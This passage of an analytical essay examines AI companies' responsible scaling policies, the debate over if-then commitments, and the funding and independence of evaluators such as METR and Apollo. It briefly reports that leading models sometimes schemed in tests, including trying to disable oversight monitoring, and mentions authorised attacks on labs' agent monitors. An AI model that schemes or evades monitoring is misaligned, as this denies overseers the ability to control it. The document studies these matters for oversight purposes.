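The approach also requires the public to accept promises that are meant to change. In 2023 Habryka noticed that people read RSPs as both forecasts and promises. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said he was surprised that people treated revisions as betrayals. He said changing a policy had become very painful, which he and METR had not envisioned.

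Karnofsky was more cautious about asking governments to work this way, because every change to a law means another political fight. He suggested that legislators could require companies to publish risk practices with certain broad qualities and let the companies decide the details, which is close to what California later did. He also suggested government institutes that could publish advice but not enforce it, and laws to guide courts on which lawsuits people could bring over AI harms.

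### Marriage, money and the order of events

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, a month after the last two papers. Anthropic did not announce the hire. Mathews and Goldman (2025) broke the story in Fortune, in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, after he updated his LinkedIn profile. Anthropic confirmed to them that he was working on its responsible scaling policy and reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. They also reported that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei had once been roommates, and that Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei had lived with Dario while they were engaged. Karnofsky had also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021.

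Both December papers end by disclosing that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The disclosures do not mention a future job at Anthropic, and there is no public evidence of whether he had already agreed to take one.

Karnofsky described most of the scheme on a podcast in July 2023, 18 months before Anthropic hired him, so his job there cannot explain why he first believed in it. But he was already married to Anthropic's president by then, and the marriage may have influenced his views.

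Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours raised this concern with Karnofsky in 2025 and estimated the family's stake in Anthropic at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called it completely legitimate. He said he had never cared much about money but did not expect people to believe that, and he advised them to judge his arguments without trusting him.

Some of what Karnofsky wrote before joining Anthropic went against its commercial interest. In 2023 he said he would prefer a worldwide halt, and in his Carnegie example a company that lacked the right safeguards could not even store a dangerous model. After he joined, he moved away from parts of that example. At Carnegie he had wanted security that made it highly unlikely a terrorist could obtain the weights. By July 2025 he thought a lone attacker stealing the weights was a very small part of the threat, since anyone able to steal,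 retrain and run a large model probably had easier options. He also thought it unreasonable to ask one company to pause while its competitors went ahead, and he later led the rewrite that removed Anthropic's promise to do so.

Karnofsky's reasons may be good, and he had supported an escape clause since 2023. But these changes came after he took the job and suited his employer, so the movement explanation fits them better than it fits his original belief.

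### GovAI asks how much risk is too much

Researchers at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had weaker ties to Anthropic and METR, though Open Philanthropy has helped fund them. They also had similar ideas early on. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for developers to coordinate pauses based on evaluations. Their colleague Markus Anderljung co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* with Paul Christiano and others.

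In June 2024, three months before Karnofsky's primer, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguished three kinds of threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation. It is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, so they would use it only to decide which models need a closer look. Companies were already using capability thresholds. A risk threshold directly caps the probability of a given amount of harm, as when American aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours.

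They accepted capability thresholds as the main trigger for stronger safeguards, because capabilities are much easier to test than risk. They objected that companies seemed to ask whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and mostly ignored how likely that was. The likelihood also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society defends itself.

Karnofsky's threshold is a 10 percent chance that a malicious novice succeeds with the model's advice. The risk from a model exactly at that threshold depends on how often people try and what other safeguards exist. If one such person tries every year and nothing else stops them, the model would lead to about one catastrophe a decade. If one person tries every century and companies selling synthetic DNA catch nine in ten attempts, the same model would lead to about one every 10,000 years, a thousandth of the risk.

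Even the lower figure, one in 10,000, would be far too high in other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, so the lower figure is a hundred times the most lenient limit. They mainly warned that ignoring likelihood could make thresholds too strict, because defences might prevent the harm, while Campos had feared that thresholds were too lax. Nobody can tell which of them is right without an estimate of how many people would try to cause the harm.

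Their solution was for a company or regulator to first decide how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the routes from a model's abilities to harm and finds the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its models against it as before.

They did not want decisions to rest on the risk estimate alone. AI has caused too few accidents to calculate the risk from, and a company could choose assumptions that produce an acceptably low estimate. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk exists is acceptable, but it increases the temptation to lower the estimate. They suggested that regulators check the estimates or require companies to bring in outside assessors.

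They also worried that every company could justify recklessness by pointing to the others. The same worry had led Anthropic to leave rivals' models out of its baseline in 2023. Google DeepMind's current framework allows comparison with rivals' models.

Koessler and colleagues at GovAI thought that companies should start experimenting with limits at once, but that regulators were the most legitimate body to set them. Karnofsky had also expected regulation eventually, but he wanted regulators to build on commitments that had worked in practice. The GovAI researchers thought that practice could not settle how much danger to accept in return for the benefits of AI, and that the public had to decide.

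### Grading the companies

GovAI published its second paper, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, in September 2024, the same month as Karnofsky's primer. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) credited METR with a crucial role in popularising such frameworks and proposed a rubric that outsiders could use to judge them. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators to guide the grading. Two criteria cover whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, three cover whether the company will follow it, and two cover whether outsiders can check.

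Under the first criterion, credibility, graders judge a framework by whether it would work and give no credit for matching the best existing practice alone. Alaga and colleagues accepted that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone could formally verify that it was safe. They therefore adopted the companies' format without assuming that any company's version was adequate.

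Another criterion is feasibility. A company scores badly on it if its safety depends on promises it may be unable to keep, for example because the necessary science does not exist yet. A strict promise to pause until researchers solve an open problem might earn an A for credibility but an F for feasibility. Karnofsky reached a similar view while working at Anthropic, saying in 2025 that commitments best push a company to improve its safeguards when they are tough but achievable.

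The two sides disagreed more clearly about what critics should do. Karnofsky wanted them to watch how quickly companies revised their frameworks. Regular revision is one of the rubric's 21 indicators, alongside empirical evidence, safety margins and third-party audits. Alaga and colleagues wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that governments should ultimately do the grading, with input from academics and civil society.

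They acknowledged the rubric's limits. Many criteria are hard to measure objectively, and few people have the expertise to apply them, so the available graders might come from the same small community as the people who wrote the frameworks. The rubric shows what a company should improve but not how. It also gives every criterion equal weight, although a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness (how well it allows for uncertainty) and an A for everything else would deserve no praise.

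### Uptake further away

SaferAI, the nonprofit Campos founded, went on to grade companies itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 25 percent on whether it had defined numerical thresholds for all its risks. Only its threshold for AI research came close to being numerical, and Anthropic had not explained how it would measure the acceleration it described. SaferAI was still making Campos's 2023 objection, now by scoring the frameworks he had attacked.

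Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used the companies' policies to write general guidance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds, among others, and describes several of Anthropic's as qualitative.

The most distant example comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes a "Yellow Line" of early-warning thresholds below the "Red Line" of extreme danger. Models below the Yellow Line would need only basic testing, while more capable ones would need stricter assurance. The paper cites Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and presents its proposal as a way to complement and extend such policies. Anthropic had itself used the terms "red line" and "yellow line" for capabilities, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*.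 The Shanghai paper's main addition was to have scientists first reach a consensus on where the lines belong, whereas each American company had drawn its own.

A Chinese lab's adoption of this framework is better evidence for persuasion than anything from Carnegie or GovAI, because the lab had little to gain from American funders by adopting it. The lab may also have been imitating Anthropic, which was prominent and had one of the few published schemes available to copy.

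By September 2026 the wider literature on limits covered the frameworks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, discusses them alongside arms control and international humanitarian law, as industry's attempt to say which risks are intolerable. It also notes that the thresholds are still "largely qualitative and/or capability-based", more than two years after GovAI's researchers asked companies to start with the amount of risk when setting them.

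## Evaluation nonprofits: how far the idea shaped their work

A capability threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model has reached it. Karnofsky and the GovAI researchers argued about where thresholds should go but relied on others to build the tests. Two of the best-known groups building them were METR and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception. In February 2026 Oliver Habryka argued that if-then commitments had drawn most of the AI safety field's people and money into building tests and writing company policies, and that this effort had been wasted. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, disputed his claim about where the people had gone, and Karnofsky disputed that if-then commitments had drawn them there.

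### Measuring the "if"

When a commitment takes effect depends largely on who tests the model. Larkfield, the fictional company from the first section, kept training because its model scored 48 percent at 10 units of effective compute, below its alarm of 60. Suppose an outside team takes the same model, spends a month on better prompts and tools, and gets 62. On that score, Larkfield should have started on its safeguards at 10 units instead of 40. Its own staff were experienced and tried hard, but they didn't know the outsiders' techniques, and the company had no commercial reason to hope for a higher score.

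In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2025, Barnes said she had a long list of weaknesses in the companies' internal evaluations. Designing a good test also differs from writing a benchmark. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, she said that METR starts from a specific way a model could cause harm, then looks for the experiment that would reveal most about it. An if-then commitment needs this kind of test because a company can't tell from a high score on a general benchmark which safeguard it is missing.

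An outside evaluator also needs access to the model, enough time, and permission to share its findings. METR had little of this in its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, but some people came to think of it as an auditor. In 2024 METR clarified that it had audited neither model and described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. It had lacked the access that a proper evaluation requires, and under confidentiality agreements it had no right to report its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release.

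In 2023, METR therefore measured something like an "if" without a "then" that an outsider could enforce. Barnes later explained that METR had published the clarification partly to avoid "safety-washing", or giving companies an unearned reputation for oversight. METR could not promise thorough tests for every leading lab at short notice and did not want to discourage competitors by seeming to already be doing the work.

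Barnes thought METR's limited capacity was a smaller obstacle to outside evaluation than the labs' reluctance to share access and information. Some kinds of checking required little from METR, such as reviewing a company's draft RSP, going through a checklist of good testing practice, or sitting inside a lab to watch how it ran its evaluations. She thought it would be misleading to conclude that Anthropic was eager for more outside evaluation but couldn't find anyone able to do it.

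Barnes also liked an idea, which she credited to "Paul" (presumably Christiano), for checking whether a lab keeps the "then" part of its commitment. The lab would publish specific statements, and its employees could anonymously attach public corrections or caveats. She thought this would work very well for a promise to pause at a given capability until a given safeguard was ready. Outside testers can find out what a model can do, but employees are much better placed to know whether the company is preparing to keep its promise.

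### METR in 2023, 2024 and 2026

In September 2023 METR both tested models and promoted RSPs. In a 2025 talk titled *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter of METR said that METR first worked out what to ask of companies in early 2023, with input from Christiano and other advisers. Dario Amodei remembered talking with Christiano a few months before that, so the two accounts are consistent.

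In July 2024 METR was still both building evaluations and asking what people should do about the results, a description Barnes agreed with in the AXRP interview. But its emphasis had begun to shift. In its clarification about auditing, METR said its top priority was developing the science of evaluations, and it wanted to produce methods that a government, a company or another nonprofit could use. A test built for general use can serve an RSP, but it would be just as useful to a regulator with no interest in RSPs.

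METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its announcements, gives some idea of what this meant in practice. In December 2023 METR offered to pay for difficult tasks to test AI agents on, and in May 2024 it was hiring engineers to build tests of whether AI could do AI research. In January 2025 it argued that testing before public release was not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only the company's staff are using it. This was partly a criticism of company practice and partly an argument for extending the original idea, since METR's 2023 framework had covered training as well as release.

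METR's best-known result since then measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, and it sets no threshold. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs an agent on the same tasks many times and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. When Barnes discussed the result with Wiblin in *The most important graph in AI right now* (2025), the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and the figure had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would reach eight hours in 21 months.

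Like the autonomy test in Anthropic's first policy, on which METR had advised, the method rates tasks by how long they take people. Anthropic's tasks took two to eight hours. But the same model can look very different on the two measures. Suppose a model succeeds on one attempt in ten at each of Anthropic's five tasks. With ten independent attempts at each, it has about a 65 percent chance of passing any one task and about a 77 percent chance of passing at least three, which would have put it over Anthropic's threshold. Its time horizon would still be well under two hours, because it fails nine times in ten.

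Anthropic wanted an early warning. METR's curve is better for showing how quickly agents are improving, and no company has to act when it reaches a particular level. It is also meant for a wider audience. Barnes told Wiblin that people should not assume experts had the situation under control: "I am an expert telling you you should freak out."

METR kept working on policy when it turned to time horizons. Painter said in his 2025 talk that his team would spend that year on the problems with frontier safety policies, and METR was still updating its comparison of the companies' frameworks in December. By late 2026, though, METR described itself as a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It presented its RSP work as something it had done "previously", writing that it had prototyped a way for developers to scale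 their planned safeguards according to measured capabilities, and that many developers had since adopted policies built on the idea.

This is more a claim of success than a retraction. But METR mentions only safeguards and measurements in its summary, whereas in 2023 it also required every RSP to include a commitment to pause.

METR's 2026 announcements fit the new description. It posted 14 between January and early November. Four reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. Two described attacks METR staff had carried out, with permission, on the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. Two summarised tests of new models before release, three concerned incidents and how models might hide misbehaviour, and three covered METR's funding and security. None gave companies advice on writing a framework. The announcements don't cover all of METR's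 work, since they omit the time-horizon study, but METR also named no policy work among the main projects it would fund with the roughly $71 million it raised in 2026.

A nonprofit that reviews a company's risk reports is doing a version of what METR asked for in 2023 under the heading of accountability. METR seems to have kept the parts of the framework about measuring and checking, and left thresholds and pauses mostly to others. It did much of this before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, so METR was probably not just following the lab.

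### Apollo's different question

Apollo fits Habryka's account less well than METR does. It launched in May 2023, four months before the first RSP, and its stated concern was strategic deception, in which a model misleads people to get something. It planned to look for this by testing models' behavior and studying their inner workings. In December 2024 it reported that several leading models sometimes schemed in tests, for example by trying to disable monitoring that kept them from pursuing a goal they had been given.

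Hubinger distinguishes between testing what a model can do and testing what it would try to do. Most of Apollo's work bears on the second question, or on whether a model could hide the answer. The first RSPs had thresholds for weapons and autonomy but nothing comparable for deception, so Apollo was not supplying the "if" in those policies, though it may have hoped to do so for later ones. If-then commitments can also help an organisation attract staff and grants even if it was not founded to serve them, which is closer to what Habryka was claiming.

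### The exchange of February 2026

Habryka made his case in the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's essay defending Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. By his account, the field had faced a choice about three years earlier. Some people, including Habryka, wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already moving too fast and ask for rules to slow it immediately. Others thought it was too early for that and wanted companies and governments to make conditional promises instead.

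He wrote that most of the resources went to the second plan, in which organisations such as METR and Apollo would develop tests to provide the "ifs", and people inside companies and governments would develop the "thens". He thought this had affected where people in AI safety worked more than any other single decision, and that evaluations had become the most prestigious work in the field. But he said that no company or country had signed up to real if-then commitments, and that the few that had tried anything similar regretted it. He concluded that "If-then commitments are dead" and called the effort a huge waste of resources.

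Mowshowitz drew the same connection in April in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the point of concentrating on METR and Apollo had been that evaluations could provide the "if" that triggers a "then", and that everyone now knew such commitments did not work.

Part of this is overstated, since most of the companies' published frameworks contained capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. Habryka's claim is more defensible if he meant promises that a company cannot rewrite when they become burdensome. One commenter, who had argued against him in an earlier discussion, disagreed with significant parts of the comment but said that Habryka's view of RSPs had held up better.

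Someone else objected that Habryka had exaggerated the share of effort involved, since many people, including those at Redwood Research, had been working on ways to understand or reduce the danger of misaligned AI. Habryka replied that he thought "most" was roughly accurate and estimated, with the qualifier "like IDK", that around 60 percent of talent and funding had gone to plans of this kind. He gave no data for the estimate. He also said he was excluding the labs, although it is unclear whether that applied to the 60 percent or only to his remark that few places did the other kind of work.

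#### How many people METR took

When a commenter said that METR and Apollo had both moved away from the strategy at least a year earlier, Habryka answered that he was confused about what METR was now trying to achieve. Barnes replied that METR continually assesses how dangerous current and near-future systems are, so that an AI catastrophe doesn't take the world by surprise. According to Barnes, METR aims to be "boring and neutral" and to explain rather than persuade, and its evidence should help governments act sensibly if they become more willing to act.

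Barnes believed this had been METR's plan throughout, but she said her memory was not great and she might have emphasized conditional commitments more in the past. She almost certainly did, given how strongly METR's first post about RSPs promoted them.

She also disputed that METR had used up much of the field's talent. After narrowing a claim she had first overstated, she wrote that only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another commenter disagreed and recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. The commenter gave short histories for 14 of them, including a longtime Open Philanthropy grantmaker, two people who had done doctorates at Stuart Russell's AI safety centre in Berkeley, a former MIRI researcher, and Barnes herself. The commenter thought most of them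 would otherwise be working on some related project.

Of the 14, Barnes counted one without reservation, and herself and one other as atypical cases. She accepted that it would be reasonable to count the grantmaker, and she was unsure about the MIRI researcher. The other nine had never held a full-time safety job, or had held one that was not technical. She then added David Rein, whom the commenter had missed, as the clearest example. Her definition therefore covers two people if applied strictly and six if every doubtful case counts. Her METR staff profile, *Beth Barnes*, supports counting her, because it describes work at OpenAI on overseeing models and testing them for misalignment. The number has probably risen since, as METR's technical staff now includes Ryan Greenblatt, formerly of Redwood.

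For comparison, Barnes named 30 Anthropic researchers who had previously worked on safety elsewhere, and expected about two of the names to be wrong. Another commenter agreed that Anthropic, unlike METR, had taken a great many people from technical safety work.

This answered a narrower complaint than Habryka's. He replied that technical safety work was among the less valuable things people could do, and that he was more concerned about generalists, people who start organisations, and people who communicate well. By that standard, the nine people Barnes had excluded should be counted too. Habryka agreed that METR had taken fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI, but ranked METR and Apollo next after the labs. Someone pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute was probably much larger than either, and that Coefficient Giving probably employed more generalists than METR.

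#### Which came first

Karnofsky disputed that if-then commitments had caused the emphasis on evaluations, writing that it predated them and had attracted more resources at almost every point. Evaluations have several uses that don't depend on a company's promise, such as informing the public. He added that most people in AI safety work on neither evaluations nor commitments.

The dates support him on the first point, since the tests of GPT-4 and Apollo's launch both came before the first RSP. Habryka accepted that METR's interest in evaluations came first, but said that evaluations became fashionable at about the same time as RSPs. He had talked to many people considering joining METR or Apollo and had assessed both for grants, and the case for RSPs had seemed central in those discussions. He thought that the evaluators went back to informing policymakers and the public when RSPs proved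 disappointing as a route to regulation, but that much of their staff and money had come because of RSPs. He was "not overwhelmingly confident" of this.

Both accounts can be true, because an interest in testing can come first and still grow much faster once a policy depends on the tests.

Habryka then defended his larger claim by including the labs. He estimated that almost half of all safety talent worked at Anthropic, and that the RSP had set the direction of most safety work there in 2024 and 2025. Karnofsky, whose main job at Anthropic was the RSP, said this did not sound remotely right. He said the policy had given a lot of safety work an organising framework, but the work would have made sense without it. Habryka conceded that he had overstated the ratios and lowered his estimate to about 15 to 20 percent of the work at Anthropic.

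That concession weakens the 60 percent figure more than either of them noted. If half the field's talent is at Anthropic, and 15 to 20 percent of that half was working because of the RSP, Anthropic contributes 7.5 to 10 percentage points. Reaching 60 would take at least 50 more points, which means everyone outside Anthropic. Many of them were plainly doing something else, so the figure can't be right for talent across the whole field. It could still be right if Habryka was leaving out the labs, or if funding was much more concentrated than talent.

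### What records could settle

Nearly all the numbers in the exchange are recollections or guesses by people with a stake in the answer, though some would be fairly easy to check.

| Claim | What it rests on | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 percent of talent and funding went to evaluations and conditional commitments (Habryka) | Impression | Grants by year and purpose; staff numbers at labs, nonprofits and policy institutes |
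| Two or three METR staff came from full-time technical safety jobs (Barnes) | Knowledge of her own staff, with a narrow definition | Staff histories and start dates |
| About half of METR's staff had spent years around AI safety (another commenter) | Names the commenter recognised | The same histories, with a broader definition |
| Almost half of safety talent is at Anthropic (Habryka) | Impression | Staff lists, once people agree on what counts as safety work |
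| The RSP accounts for 15 to 20 percent of Anthropic's work (Habryka) | Revised guess | Anthropic's internal planning records |
| Evaluations always drew more resources than if-then commitments (Karnofsky) | Recollection | Grant descriptions from before and after September 2023 |

The grant records would be the most useful because they are dated. If funding for evaluations was already rising steeply before September 2023 and continued at the same rate, Karnofsky's account looks better. A sharp increase afterwards would favour Habryka's, although the release of GPT-4 that year also made many people more worried about AI and could have caused an increase without RSPs.

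Classification would be a problem even with complete records. Suppose a funder gave METR $1 million in 2024, and METR spent $150,000 on policy work and the rest on building tests. Someone who thinks the tests existed to serve RSPs would count the whole million towards if-then commitments, while Karnofsky would presumably count $150,000. Grant write-ups could narrow this gap if they gave the funder's reasons. People's reasons for joining these organizations would help in the same way. The best evidence of those would be what applicants to METR and Apollo wrote about RSPs, but neither organization has any obvious reason to publish that.

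Hiring and grant data cannot show that the money was wasted, because that depends on what it would otherwise have funded. Habryka preferred making companies liable for harm, placing moratoriums on new data centres, and talking directly with policymakers about extinction. He thought these had gained more political support than conditional rules, citing proposals in California and Congress. Karnofsky had seen almost no interest in deliberately slowing AI down, and thought that testing for dangerous abilities and responding with safeguards had changed how companies behaved. Another participant had campaigned for a conditional treaty and would happily have backed an unconditional one, but had found no interest in either.

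## Staff moves and money

Habryka and Karnofsky argued mostly from memory about where the AI safety field's people and money had gone. Announcements, staff pages and old forum posts give firmer dates for some of the people who shaped, defended or criticised RSPs. A job can't have given someone a view they already held, so the table lists each person's job moves alongside their earliest recorded view.

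| Person | Earliest recorded position on RSPs | Job moves | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Discussed the idea with Dario Amodei in late 2022, by Amodei's account | OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), 2021; US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Founded ARC before the idea; joined government after it |
| Beth Barnes | Led the team that published the framework, September 2023 | OpenAI to ARC, 2022 | Move |
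| Chris Painter | For; METR credited him with help on the wording, September 2023 | None since; still at METR in 2025 | No move |
| Evan Hubinger | For, October 2023, after helping to draft Anthropic's policy | MIRI to Anthropic, by 2023 | Move |
| Holden Karnofsky | For, July 2023 | Open Philanthropy to Carnegie, April 2024; Anthropic, January 2025 | Position |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Mildly for, October 2023; more cynical later | Redwood Research to METR, by late 2026 | Position |
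| Ajeya Cotra | Unclear | Open Philanthropy to METR, by 2026 | Unclear |
| Oliver Habryka | Against the policies as written, October 2023 | None; still a critic from outside the labs in 2026 | No move |

Barnes left OpenAI to test models for dangerous abilities, and her team began working out what to ask of companies only in early 2023. Her move brought testing expertise from a lab to a nonprofit, and the policy came later. Because she came from OpenAI, not Anthropic, her move also doesn't explain how METR and Anthropic came to share a framework.

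Hubinger's case fits the explanation based on staff moves better. He came from MIRI, whose view of RSPs was among the most pessimistic, and soon publicly defended Anthropic's policy. But he still sympathised with people who wanted a permanent stop, so his preferred method seems to have changed more than his view of the danger.

The strongest tie, which predates every position in the table, is that Christiano, Barnes and Amodei all worked at OpenAI before any of them worked on RSPs. Amodei and Christiano had left by early 2021, almost two years before the conversation Amodei remembers. That favours a common origin, since people who had been colleagues for years didn't need a new hire to bring them the idea.

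Greenblatt and Cotra joined METR long after it published the framework, when it had turned to assessing companies, so neither could have brought RSPs there. The table is biased because it covers only people prominent enough to have published their opinions. A junior employee who took a draft policy from one organisation to another would not appear in it.

### Who pays for the work

METR depends on donations and reports that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. It also thanks the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Expa.org, and the Sijbrandij, LaCentra-Sumerlin and Astralis foundations. Britain's AI Security Institute has contributed, as have people from the trading firm Jane Street and individuals including David Farhi, Geoff Ralston, Dylan Field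 and Steve Newman. Some donations come through pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, or on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The European AI Office pays METR for a small technical contract.

METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, a rule it repeats to donors in *Why donate?*. METR used to be less strict. In an earlier forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. She volunteered this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives.

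The present rule still leaves ways for people with financial ties to AI labs to fund evaluators. Suppose a founder of the fictional lab Larkfield gives $20 million to a pooled fund, and the fund's managers decide to support an evaluator that tests Larkfield's models. A rule like METR's would apparently allow the grant because the founder did not direct it. Investors may also fall outside the rule because they are not employees. Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy Schmidt Sciences is on METR's list, took part in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

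Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led that $124 million round. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, identifies him as the main funder of SaferAI and a backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The article adds that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its ratings and that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. SaferAI has nevertheless lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, while still ranking it first. SaferAI could be grading fairly, or it could be harsh on every company and slightly kinder to Anthropic. Telling which would require comparing its rankings with those of graders who have no such tie.

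The same article reports that Open Philanthropy gave METR's parent about $1.5 million in 2022. Its larger totals are questionable because it gives $336 million as both Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety since 2017 and its spending on all causes since 2011. The date of the grant matters more here than the exact amount, because METR's team had not yet turned to RSPs in 2022. The grant may have helped METR to exist, but that is a weaker claim than saying Open Philanthropy bought METR's support for RSPs.

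Open Philanthropy has also supported Apollo and GovAI. GovAI's researchers accepted capability thresholds but criticised how companies set them, so the funding evidently did not require praise for the companies' policies. A funder that picks researchers it already agrees with would get broad agreement without asking for it, so the grants can't show which way the influence ran.

METR's fundraising suggests that its later money went to work other than RSPs. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a new line of work on risk assessment, to check regularly whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. METR thought each of its main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026. It raised about $71 million that year, after it had largely stopped promoting RSPs, so the new money can't explain why it had promoted them in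 2023.

Other evaluators have different funding policies. Apollo Research generally asks companies to pay market rates for its evaluations, because it thinks evaluators should earn a fair price, as they do in more established industries. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, accepts donations from AI companies' employees and publishes the share of its revenue that comes from those donations.

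| Evaluator | What it takes from AI companies or their staff | Limits it sets |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Free access to models | No company money; no gifts from frontier-company employees |
| Apollo | Fees at market value | No fee that depends on the result; no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates; staff with a financial interest step aside |
| Transluce | 32 percent of 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts | No editorial control for funders; public disclosure of the share and of any paid evaluation |

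All three evaluators operate in a small market. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents companies publish about their models' abilities and risks. Companies did 68 percent of these evaluations themselves. A few philanthropic, corporate and government sources funded the outside work, and the funding was more concentrated than chance would produce. An evaluator that loses a funder in this market has few others, though the concentration doesn't show that any result was wrong.

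### The charge that METR is not independent

In September 2026 Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He named METR as an example and committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not others did. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

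Within the month, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR is not a meaningful check, mainly because of personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with connections like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and also pointed to Karnofsky's ties to both METR and Anthropic.

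The financial part of the accusation is more mixed. Gyges thought METR's free tokens (the units of text by which companies charge for using a model) would fetch many millions of dollars if resold. METR could not easily replace them, and Barnes had earlier written that several labs gave METR free access for research even when it wasn't evaluating their models. If METR offended a lab badly enough, it could therefore lose research access as well as an evaluation.

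Gyges also traced $10 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) through a RAND programme to METR. If that was part of the $71 million METR raised in 2026, it made up about 14 percent. METR names neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving among the supporters on its website, but says there are many others. Gyges suspected that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admitted being unable to prove it.

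Gyges exaggerated a real staffing problem by doubting that METR had enough relevant people for a poker game. METR's website lists 25 technical staff. Still, the whole organisation had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. A team that small can examine a few important questions closely, but it can't watch everything a company does.

The objection about authority is the hardest of these to answer. Anthropic can withdraw access that it granted voluntarily, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their report. In its 2024 statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied claiming to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". By 2026 it had become more ambitious and was looking for ways to verify what developers do to reduce risk, but it still had no legal power.

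Gyges went further, calling the comparison with banking a malicious lie and saying METR was complicit for not correcting it. The evidence doesn't support that. Amodei wrote, correctly, that embedding evaluators had a precedent in banking, but the comparison is misleading because it leaves out the law that makes a bank supervisor hard to remove.

### What the conflict rules catch

In the public summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and to disclosing any that remain in its reports on companies. A longer document contains the rest of the policy. METR's reports also include a checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that has published minimum conditions for independent testing, known as AEF-1.

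Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, looks for gaps in that document. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation works for the company or its direct competitors at the same time. If a researcher leaves a company in January, joins an evaluator in February, tests the company's newest model in June and discusses a job with the company in July, the truthful answer is still no. The journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months, so its rule would cover the earlier job.

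Bak-Coleman found cases of staff moving, or discussing a move, between METR and the labs it assesses. One evaluator on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025, and METR credited him in its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The checklist for that report doesn't mention his old job, though he had announced the move only about eight months earlier.

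Bak-Coleman seems to have learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, so METR was open with readers about a conflict that the checklist did not ask about. But disclosure leaves the person on the team, whereas Apollo's rule is to remove staff with a financial interest from the evaluation. A prospective salary is not the same as shares, but it could influence someone in much the same way.

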